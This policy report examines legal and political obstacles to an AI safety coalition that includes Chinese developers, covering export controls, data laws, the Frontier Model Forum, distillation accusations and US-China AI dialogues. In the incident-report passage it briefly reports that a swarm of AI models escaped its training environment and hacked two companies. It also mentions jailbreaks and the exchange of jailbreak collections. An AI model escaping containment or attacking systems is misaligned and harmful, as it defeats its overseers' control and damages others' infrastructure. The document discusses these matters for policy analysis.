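For a coalition, the rules on joint research matter most. The ministry says that exports through joint research could go ahead almost as soon as the company declares them, but the paperwork could be tedious. A company can register several technologies on one form if they all go to the same recipient, but otherwise it must normally file separately. A developer that gave one controlled method to ten foreign members might therefore have to register it ten times.

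There is little evidence yet of how the system works. On 22 October, six days after registration began, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The speed is encouraging, but both companies were registering commercial products that the government wants to succeed abroad. Officials may be slower to process a request to show an unreleased model to American competitors.

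The exemption for online access may not last either. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that in July the authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft is milder. Before publishing it, the commerce ministry consulted major companies, which had an interest in keeping their foreign customers.

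### The outbound investment rules

The State Council's regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Haynes Boone's *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes it as China's first general regulation of such investment. Article 13 of the regulation forbids Chinese investors to use a foreign investment to export banned technology, and requires them to get permission for restricted technology.

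Article 13's definition of exporting includes "dispatching technical personnel across borders", giving technical guidance and arranging training, according to the translation quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. An engineer who explains a controlled training method to colleagues at a foreign subsidiary could break the rule without sending a file. American export law treats conversations similarly.

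Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations*, another legal guide, makes clear that this rule applies only in connection with outbound investment. A Chinese developer that pays dues to a coalition and sends someone to its meetings has probably not made an investment. Buying a share in a joint testing laboratory in Geneva would be an investment, and the developer would need permission before its engineers could help the laboratory with a restricted technology. A Chinese AI company would find it harder to contribute staff and equipment to a shared facility, as ITER's members do, than to exchange reports.

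Article 15 adds a security review, which the commerce ministry leads jointly with China's main planning agency. The review can cover an investment both when a company makes it and when the company sells its assets or shares. A Chinese member of a jointly owned laboratory might therefore need official consent to leave as well as to join.

### Data and state secrets

China's Data Security Law of 2021 protects "core data", which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, and a less sensitive class called "important data". The draft export catalogue uses the same terms. It would ban the export of models that have been trained on core data and provide services, and restrict the export of those trained on important data.

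In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules on sending data abroad. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends important data abroad. It also needs one once it has sent out ordinary personal information on more than a million people in a calendar year, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. Data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains no important data or personal information. Companies need not treat data as important unless officials have told them to or have published a notice that covers it.

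Most test results would pass easily. A table of how often a model refused to help build a weapon contains no personal information, and officials are unlikely to have classed it as important data. Incident reports are harder to share. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit a crime, the developer could remove the user's name and share an account of what happened. But if an AI agent disrupted a power grid, the kind of accident a coalition would most want to hear about, the logs might well contain important data, and the security assessment could last longer than the emergency.

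The Data Security Law also requires approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. A Chinese developer could find it harder to file reports with a coalition that automatically passed its members' reports to national regulators.

According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that China's internet regulator was investigating the AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, an American model.

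China's state-secrets law, last revised in 2024, covers scientific and technological secrets as well as military and diplomatic ones. Giving a secret to a foreigner requires approval, and so does foreign travel by people whose jobs give them access to secrets. The law does not make a private company's safety research secret, but a developer that also builds models for the army or the police may hold secret material, and it could not open those systems to outside inspectors without approval.

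The law's practical effect is probably broader, because officials decide what is secret and a company may not know which information qualifies. A Chinese researcher who guesses wrong can go to prison, so many will prefer to share only what their employer has already published.

### The Singapore laboratory under Chinese rules

The hypothetical Singapore laboratory, which is 30 percent owned by a Chinese state fund and has a research office in Beijing, would have to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. For the laboratory to enter the CHIPS programmes, the fund would have to sell at least part of its stake. That sale could require a Chinese security review because the fund is a Chinese investor with a foreign holding.

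Moving its Beijing researchers to Singapore could also cause the laboratory problems. They would no longer be foreign entities of concern under the American rules, but they might need Chinese approval to leave, and a Chinese official could see the move as a repeat of what Manus did. If they stayed in Beijing and sent a controlled method to their colleagues in Singapore, that would still be an export under the ministry's test, because the method would cross the border.

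None of this would stop the laboratory from joining a coalition that exchanged published work. Its Singapore staff could also contribute research they had done entirely in Singapore, as long as it used no controlled technology from Beijing.

### What Beijing encourages

The Chinese government does not want to isolate its AI companies from the rest of the world. Xi Jinping called for open source and international collaboration in his speech at the 2026 World AI Conference. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of models that their American competitors would keep private, and the draft catalogue protects that practice. As a result, foreign researchers can study the internal workings of some of China's best models without asking for permission.

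Officials also support, in principle, cooperation on AI safety. When the commerce ministry announced the draft, its spokesman called for dialogue with all countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. The month before, China and the United States had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Publishing models is a poor substitute for membership in a coalition. A developer chooses when to release a model, usually after testing it, but coalition members would want to know about dangerous behaviour earlier, including in models that are never released. Published weights also come without the training data, details of failed experiments, or access to the people who could explain them.

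### Beijing's possible motives

The simplest explanation for the restrictions is that officials fear losing people and know-how. It fits the travel rules and the Manus decision, which both concern skilled staff who might end up working for American companies. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article concludes that China now treats elite scientists and engineers as strategic assets.

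Open releases are compatible with this policy because a published model reveals much less about how to build the next one than the team that trained it could. Beijing can let companies give away finished models and still limit leakage if it keeps the engineers. The policy may still backfire. Tom's Hardware suggests that ambitious engineers may leave before they become important enough to need approval, and that Chinese researchers abroad may decide not to return.

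Bargaining is another possible motive. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the draft catalogue could be a response to Western restrictions on technology. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, accused certain countries of holding back Chinese research while forcing China to transfer technology, and said the catalogue would stop them from "cherry-picking" the best of it. The outbound investment regulation also lets the government retaliate against foreign barriers.

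The ministry denies that the draft targets any country, and the draft's contents partly support the denial. A government that wanted to pressure foreign users of Chinese AI would restrict what they use most, but the draft does not restrict online access or published models. The licence requirement could still become a bargaining tool later, because officials can tighten it without a new law.

Beijing may also want cooperation to pass through channels it controls. The draft would make exports easier for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China leads. A company that must register its transfers and seek approval for its researchers' travel also cannot collaborate without officials knowing. Yet the simplified treatment of joint research does not depend on membership of any organisation, which suggests that controlling the channel is not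 the main aim.

Beijing's fear of losing talent explains the most about these restrictions, and a coalition could do more about it than about the other motives. Members could hold meetings in China, work online and agree not to recruit each other's staff. If Beijing is mainly bargaining, only a concession from another government is likely to help. If it wants to control the channel for foreign collaboration, a coalition would do better to approach the ministries before the companies. When a Chinese developer first asks to do joint safety research with an independent foreign body, officials' response would help distinguish these motives, especially if they had also received a similar request from within the China-led organisation.

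## Which AI safety bodies include Chinese developers

A Chinese developer with permission from both Washington and Beijing would still need a safety body to join. The Frontier Model Forum, the main one for companies, has only American members. Chinese scientists take part in several international groups, but most work for universities and research institutes, so they cannot share a company's incident reports or commit it to testing its models.

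| Body or agreement | Who takes part | Participants from China |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | None |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Governments | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies | Zhipu (now Z.AI), later MiniMax and 01.AI |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Six governments and ten companies | The government did not sign |
| China's AI Safety Commitments | Chinese companies | 17 companies at the start |
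| China AI Safety and Development Association | Chinese research bodies | Universities and institutes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | The government |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists, some nominated by governments | Scientists |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Invited scientists and policy experts | Mainly scientists |
| Singapore Consensus | Scientists from universities, companies and institutes | Mainly academics |

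### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to support safety research and develop good practice for "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. They invited other companies to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), the Forum's director, Meserole, told Congress in June that it still had six members and had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and testing. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a board with one representative from each company.

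The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three criteria for a new member:

1. **Capability.** The company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
2. **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them. Its safety reviews must be able to delay or stop a release, and it must support safety research, including tests by outsiders.
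3. **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's work and help to pay for it for at least three years.

Nationality, ownership and location are not among these criteria. The leading Chinese developers could probably meet the first criterion, and could meet the others if they published enough about their safety work and paid their share. Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral are not members either, so the absence of Chinese companies does not prove that the Forum is excluding them.

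The second criterion leaves the most room for judgement. An applicant can publish a guideline, but existing members may disagree about whether the applicant has a "proven commitment to AI safety". The American grant programme of the 1990s suggests that a vague test can discourage foreign companies from applying.

The hypothetical Singapore laboratory could meet the Forum's written rules more easily than those of the government programmes. Its Beijing office and a Chinese state fund's 30 percent stake would not disqualify it. The laboratory would have to show that it could build frontier models and that its safety staff could stop a release. Members might still ask whether the fund could overrule those staff.

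### What the members share

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about AI risks. It is voluntary, and the Forum limited it to member companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets past a model's safeguards.
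- **Threats**, such as the identity and methods of people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as signs that a model can help to build a biological weapon or act on its own in dangerous ways.

The Frontier Model Forum described the agreement as narrowly aimed at serious risks to national security and public safety. In February 2026, its *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop test data and guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions that could have harmful uses. The update gives no figures, so it is evidence that the companies are using the channel but not of how many problems they have fixed.

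The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". The plan does not exclude any country, so a Chinese developer could receive warnings without joining, if the Forum trusted it and American law allowed the transfer. Such warnings would be most useful before the developer releases a model's weights, because it cannot fix copies that others have downloaded.

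Even the current members are unsure what information they may share with each other. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust law and export controls allow. A Chinese member would make the export-control question harder, because the US exemption for standards work would not normally cover a confidential report.

### The distillation dispute

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, covers cases where people covertly collect outputs from another company's model, often in breach of its terms of use. The Forum warns that the new model may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. For example, a distilled model might be good at writing code but refuse far fewer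 requests for cyberattack code than the original.

OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of copying from ChatGPT soon after the Chinese company released its R1 model in January 2025. On 23 February 2026, the day the Forum published its brief, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) recounts that accusation and the American response from a Chinese point of view.

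On 6 April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information to help detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributes the claim to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Later that month the White House science office called for companies and the government to share more information about distillation.

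The Fudan analysis objects that detecting distillation was not part of the Forum's public agenda. This is only partly fair, because the 2025 agreement covers unauthorised access to models, which includes a company using false accounts to get around a ban. But distillation also threatens the members' income. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that many of the Chinese models in question are cheaper than American ones or free. The Forum's members therefore have both safety and commercial reasons to act, and SEMATECH's founders had similarly mixed motives.

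### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

In their joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), the agencies allege that the six companies made millions of requests to models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around American companies' regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

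The advisory details which models each company used, but some of the dates do not fit. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 months earlier. The claim cannot be right as written, though the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

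Reporting by Reuters separately supports the general accusation. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This is good evidence that the practice is widespread in China, but weaker evidence that six particular companies depend on it.

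China rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson said she had not read the specific reports, but *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that her ministry called for the two countries to strengthen cooperation.

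In its reply, the commerce ministry defends distillation in general more clearly than it denies the specific conduct. Its accusation of double standards has some basis, since *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American developers building on Chinese models. The Fudan analysis gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to download. A closer parallel would be an American company that used false accounts to collect the outputs of a closed Chinese model.

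### Can the Forum admit companies it guards against?

If Z.AI joined the Forum on the same terms as other members, it could receive information about suspected distillers and how to recognise them, possibly including which accounts Anthropic had noticed and how it had detected them. Giving an accused company full access to the exchange would therefore defeat one of the exchange's purposes.

Distillation defences could also interfere with joint safety research. The three agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. If one Forum member did this to another, the second could not trust its tests of the first's model. Legitimate testing can also look like distillation. The Forum acknowledges in its brief that people also use several common distillation methods, such as asking a model to set out its reasoning on hard problems, for harmless purposes.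 A Chinese laboratory testing whether Claude gives an honest account of its reasoning might send many of the same requests as one trying to copy the model.

The Forum could deal with the leak by separating its functions. Meserole describes the information-sharing arrangement as a "side agreement", so a company could in principle be a member without signing it. A Chinese developer could then help write testing methods, or exchange jailbreaks, without receiving information about threats. SEMATECH similarly let foreign chipmakers test wafer equipment but restricted their access to earlier research.

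American companies could also move their work on distillation to a separate centre that the Trump administration proposed in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, and AI companies could use it to share information about threats. According to FDD, an official said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for setting it up.

These arrangements would protect the information but not remove the distrust. Anthropic would have to share a board with a company that it or its government had accused of stealing from it. The new company could promise not to train on other members' outputs, but those members would struggle to check this for the same reason they struggle to detect distillation now.

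The dispute gives the Forum less reason to exclude other Chinese developers, such as Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, which the agencies did not accuse. These three could still apply if the Forum excluded companies only for their conduct, but a nationality rule would keep them out regardless of their conduct.

### New industry bodies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the companies based it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the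 administration.

The founders have not settled who can join. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that the first evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but that the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Many leading Chinese models are open, so the standards might eventually cover them too. However, a private American body could not force a company in China to submit to testing. The company would need a reason to want the body's approval, such as American customers who required it.

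Anthropic and OpenAI already belong to a different kind of industry body alongside a Chinese company. In December 2025 they helped found the Agentic AI Foundation, which develops open standards for AI agents. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in October that it had 305 members and that Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, had joined that quarter. Ant's admission is easier to defend than admitting a Chinese developer to the Forum would be, because the foundation exists to produce standards that anyone can use, while Forum members exchange information that is too dangerous to publish.

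### The safety institutes and two international pledges

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members compare testing methods and run joint tests, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members came from nine countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. China was not a member and had not yet named an equivalent institute. In December 2025 members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

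Companies cannot join the network, so Chinese developers would not become members even if China did. But a Chinese institute that belonged to it could learn the other members' methods and use them on Chinese models, though it might still struggle to test American ones. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give Britain's institute its latest model for testing before release, although Britain is a close American ally. The separate talks between the American and Chinese governments do not include developers either, a gap that one expert interviewed by Lim and Kok pointed out.

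The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are the clearest example of American and Chinese developers making the same safety promises. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only one of the 16 from mainland China, but MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining intolerable levels of risk and explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those levels.

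A company could join by making the commitments, without having to share anything confidential with the other signatories. This probably made Chinese participation much easier. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but American companies could still keep the same commitments because none of them had to send Zhipu any technology.

The commitments have no means of enforcement. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the published safety policies of 12 companies in 2025, and none of the companies was Chinese. Zhipu's signature is good evidence that a Chinese company can join an international pledge, though it does little to show that the pledge changes what the company does.

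The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, goes further in that its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. They also promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The promise to share alerts is closer to what a safety coalition would do, but signatories still have to decide who will receive the alerts and how quickly.

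### China's own safety bodies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed domestic industry group. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their safety work.

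These commitments overlap considerably with those made in Seoul, but they do not require a company to define a level of risk at which it would stop developing a model. DeepSeek has thus made some of the same promises as its American competitors without joining any body they belong to. A coalition that wanted only common promises could begin by comparing the two texts, but this would not give its members a way to warn each other about a dangerous incident.

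The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, is the country's nearest equivalent to a safety institute. It brings together existing research bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents Chinese AI safety research abroad, and its members do research and testing in China. Private developers such as DeepSeek do not lead it, but Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, so foreign researchers could work through the association with at least one Chinese research body that develops models.

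The World AI Cooperation Organization has a broader purpose, which is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The same article reports that the founding states signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them, and describes the organisation as part of China's effort to shape AI governance outside the UN system. The UN secretary-general nevertheless attended the signing.

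The members of the organisation China launched are states, so neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI has a seat. At its launch conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. This suggests that Beijing is at least as interested in spreading AI skills as in controlling the risks of the most advanced models. Chinese developers could still come to use the organisation for joint research, because China's draft export rules would simplify transfers among its members, but they would be unlikely to meet American developers there.

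### Channels for scientists

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an expert to an advisory panel. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Chinese developer Zhipu and several Western companies commented on drafts, but independent experts controlled the content. The report draws mainly on published research, so contributors do not need to reveal trade secrets.

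The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together a smaller group by invitation. Senior figures including Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, have taken part since the first meeting in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For instance, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or help someone to build a weapon of mass destruction. The participants could agree on these limits relatively easily because they were speaking for themselves, whereas a developer that accepted them would have to decide what to do when a profitable model came close to one.

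The April 2025 conference behind the Singapore Consensus shows how American and Chinese participation can differ. Wired reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta sent researchers, while the Chinese institutions it named were Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers from the American companies could take the agreed priorities directly to the teams that build their companies' models. A Tsinghua professor would first have to persuade a developer to adopt the priorities, and would need its permission to test an unreleased model.

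## Whether US law and politics rule out a coalition with Chinese developers

No general US law forbids an American AI developer to belong to the same organisation as a Chinese one. Even Zhipu (now Z.AI), which is on the Entity List, can keep the same Seoul safety commitments as OpenAI. The law restricts what members pass to each other, so a coalition's legality depends on its activities. Even a legal activity would be politically possible only if officials in Washington and Beijing tolerated it.

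### Five activities under US law

Zhipu is the hardest case, because even ordinary items that the US export regulations cover need a licence, which officials will probably refuse.

| Activity | Chinese developer not on the Entity List | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research together | No licence | No licence for the paper, or for drafts the authors intend to publish |
| Exchanging test methods | Usually no licence | No licence for low-level work on a published standard; otherwise probably a licence |
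| Reporting incidents | Usually no licence | Probably no licence for the bare facts, but one for unpublished technical detail |
| Sharing unpublished vulnerabilities | Depends on the flaw and the recipient | Licence |
| Giving access to model internals | Published weights are free; closed models are unsettled | Published weights are free; closed models need a licence |

The regulations treat a manuscript as published once its author sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. So an OpenAI researcher could write a safety paper with someone at Zhipu and exchange drafts. But the exemption covers only what they mean to publish. If the OpenAI researcher explained a secret training method to help the co-author understand a result, but left the method out of the paper, that conversation could be an illegal export.

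American members can share test methods with any recipient under the 2024 exemption for standards work. Zhipu could help draft a public standard for checking whether a model assists with cyberattacks, as long as the discussion involved only low-level technology. But many safety tests lose their value when developers can train on the questions, and a private question bank is neither published nor part of a standard. It is also unclear whether test questions count as "technology" under the export regulations. A question about explosives hardly helps anyone build a model, but a large set of graded answers might. American members could avoid the problem by running their private questions on the models Zhipu has published, without sending Zhipu anything.

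An incident report usually has two parts that the law treats differently. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A warning that agents had escaped and were attacking particular servers would describe an event, so it probably would not count as technology. An explanation of how they escaped probably would, because it would teach the reader something about building or defeating a secure test environment. A coalition could send the warning to every member and the explanation only to those who may lawfully receive it.

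Unpublished vulnerabilities are harder to share. American rules on hacking tools exempt information sent to whoever is responsible for fixing a flaw, but the Entity List requirement still applies. In 2020 the Commerce Department made a separate exception for reports of flaws in Huawei's own networks and equipment. A similar exception for Zhipu would let American developers warn it about a flaw in its model. They would be less willing to share a jailbreak that worked on many models, because the prompt that helped Zhipu repair its model could also help someone attack theirs. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days, so an American company would have to assume that officials might learn of its warning.

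The law on model internals has been unstable. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. The administration has since introduced a pre-release review of models, which the German Marshall Fund describes as only nominally voluntary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also tightened limits on Chinese use of advanced chips in November 2026, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. A jointly run testing centre that shared such equipment might fall under those limits even if it never showed a Chinese member an American model.

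US export law restricts what Americans share with foreigners, but not what they receive from them. Zhipu could send its incident reports to OpenAI without a US licence, if Beijing agreed, but OpenAI might need one to reply in detail. The Chinese side would then speak while the Americans kept quiet, as in some standards meetings after 2019, and Zhipu would have little reason to keep reporting.

### Conditions on government money

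Most funding conditions don't apply to companies that pay for their own safety research. The CHIPS rules concern chips and electronics, and the National Science Foundation's ban covers only the activities of its technology directorate.

Universities face a greater risk than companies. The White House has proposed extending NASA's ban on bilateral work with China to all federally funded science. If it does, a coalition could lose its American academics, though companies could still take part. A project with partners from several countries might still be lawful if the new rule follows NASA's wording.

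The law currently leaves considerable room for a coalition, largely because its limits depend on which companies are on the Entity List. If the Commerce Department also listed the other five companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September, the table's entries for Zhipu would apply to most of China's leading developers. Officials could add those companies without a new law.

### From Geneva to New York

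The official talks began with a leaders' meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Diplomats and security officials then met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's account of the Geneva meeting showed very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. This difference helps explain why the talks achieved so little, since China could count the meeting itself as a success and the Americans could not.

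Unofficial contacts continued. According to CISS (2025), a security research centre at Tsinghua University, experts from both countries met in Dubai in November 2025 for the thirteenth round of a separate dialogue and discussed how to rank AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control".

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state groups, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks but described a broader aim of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting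 ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that a month later Bessent called a Chinese lead America's biggest AI risk.

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed the system for notifying each other of AI incidents. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Moving the subject from diplomats to economic officials helps because Bessent and He are senior enough to make commitments. But they are also negotiating tariffs, and a quarrel over the trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027, could stop the safety talks too.

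### Two versions of the September agreement

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the US and China agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes the two official texts.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
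| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text did not. The difference is probably stylistic, but it could cause trouble if officials later have to define a reportable incident, because "super intelligence" might suggest only the most advanced models.

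The leaders described their aims differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public rejection of guardrails with his officials' private diplomacy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then warned that this diplomacy "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the American fact sheet did not define an incident.

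### November, and what is still missing

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human control among the topics, so the agenda Bessent described is better evidence of what Washington wanted than of what Beijing had accepted.

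Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that a human must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese account described both leaders calling for cooperation but mentioned no specific safety mechanism. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unconfirmed whether the promised November exchange took place.

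The public plan for the incident channel doesn't say how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert, who will staff the channel, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. He thought it could work without much mutual trust, because it only requires both sides to admit that they share some vulnerabilities.

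Earlier direct lines between the US and China have a poor record. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Disputes over other issues can also interrupt a channel. In August 2022, China suspended military and climate talks because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan.

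Companies have no announced role in the September agreement, although they would usually be the first to know of an incident. If an American model broke into a Chinese network, its developer would have to notice, tell a US agency and persuade officials that the incident was serious enough to alert Beijing. Beijing would then have to find and warn the network's owner. A delay at any step could make the warning useless. A safety coalition could remove some of these steps by letting developers contact each other, but the agreement does not provide for one.

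### Chip controls and cooperation at once

On 12 September, just before these talks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown in advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. He argued that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and that the United States should also slow China, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. But he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

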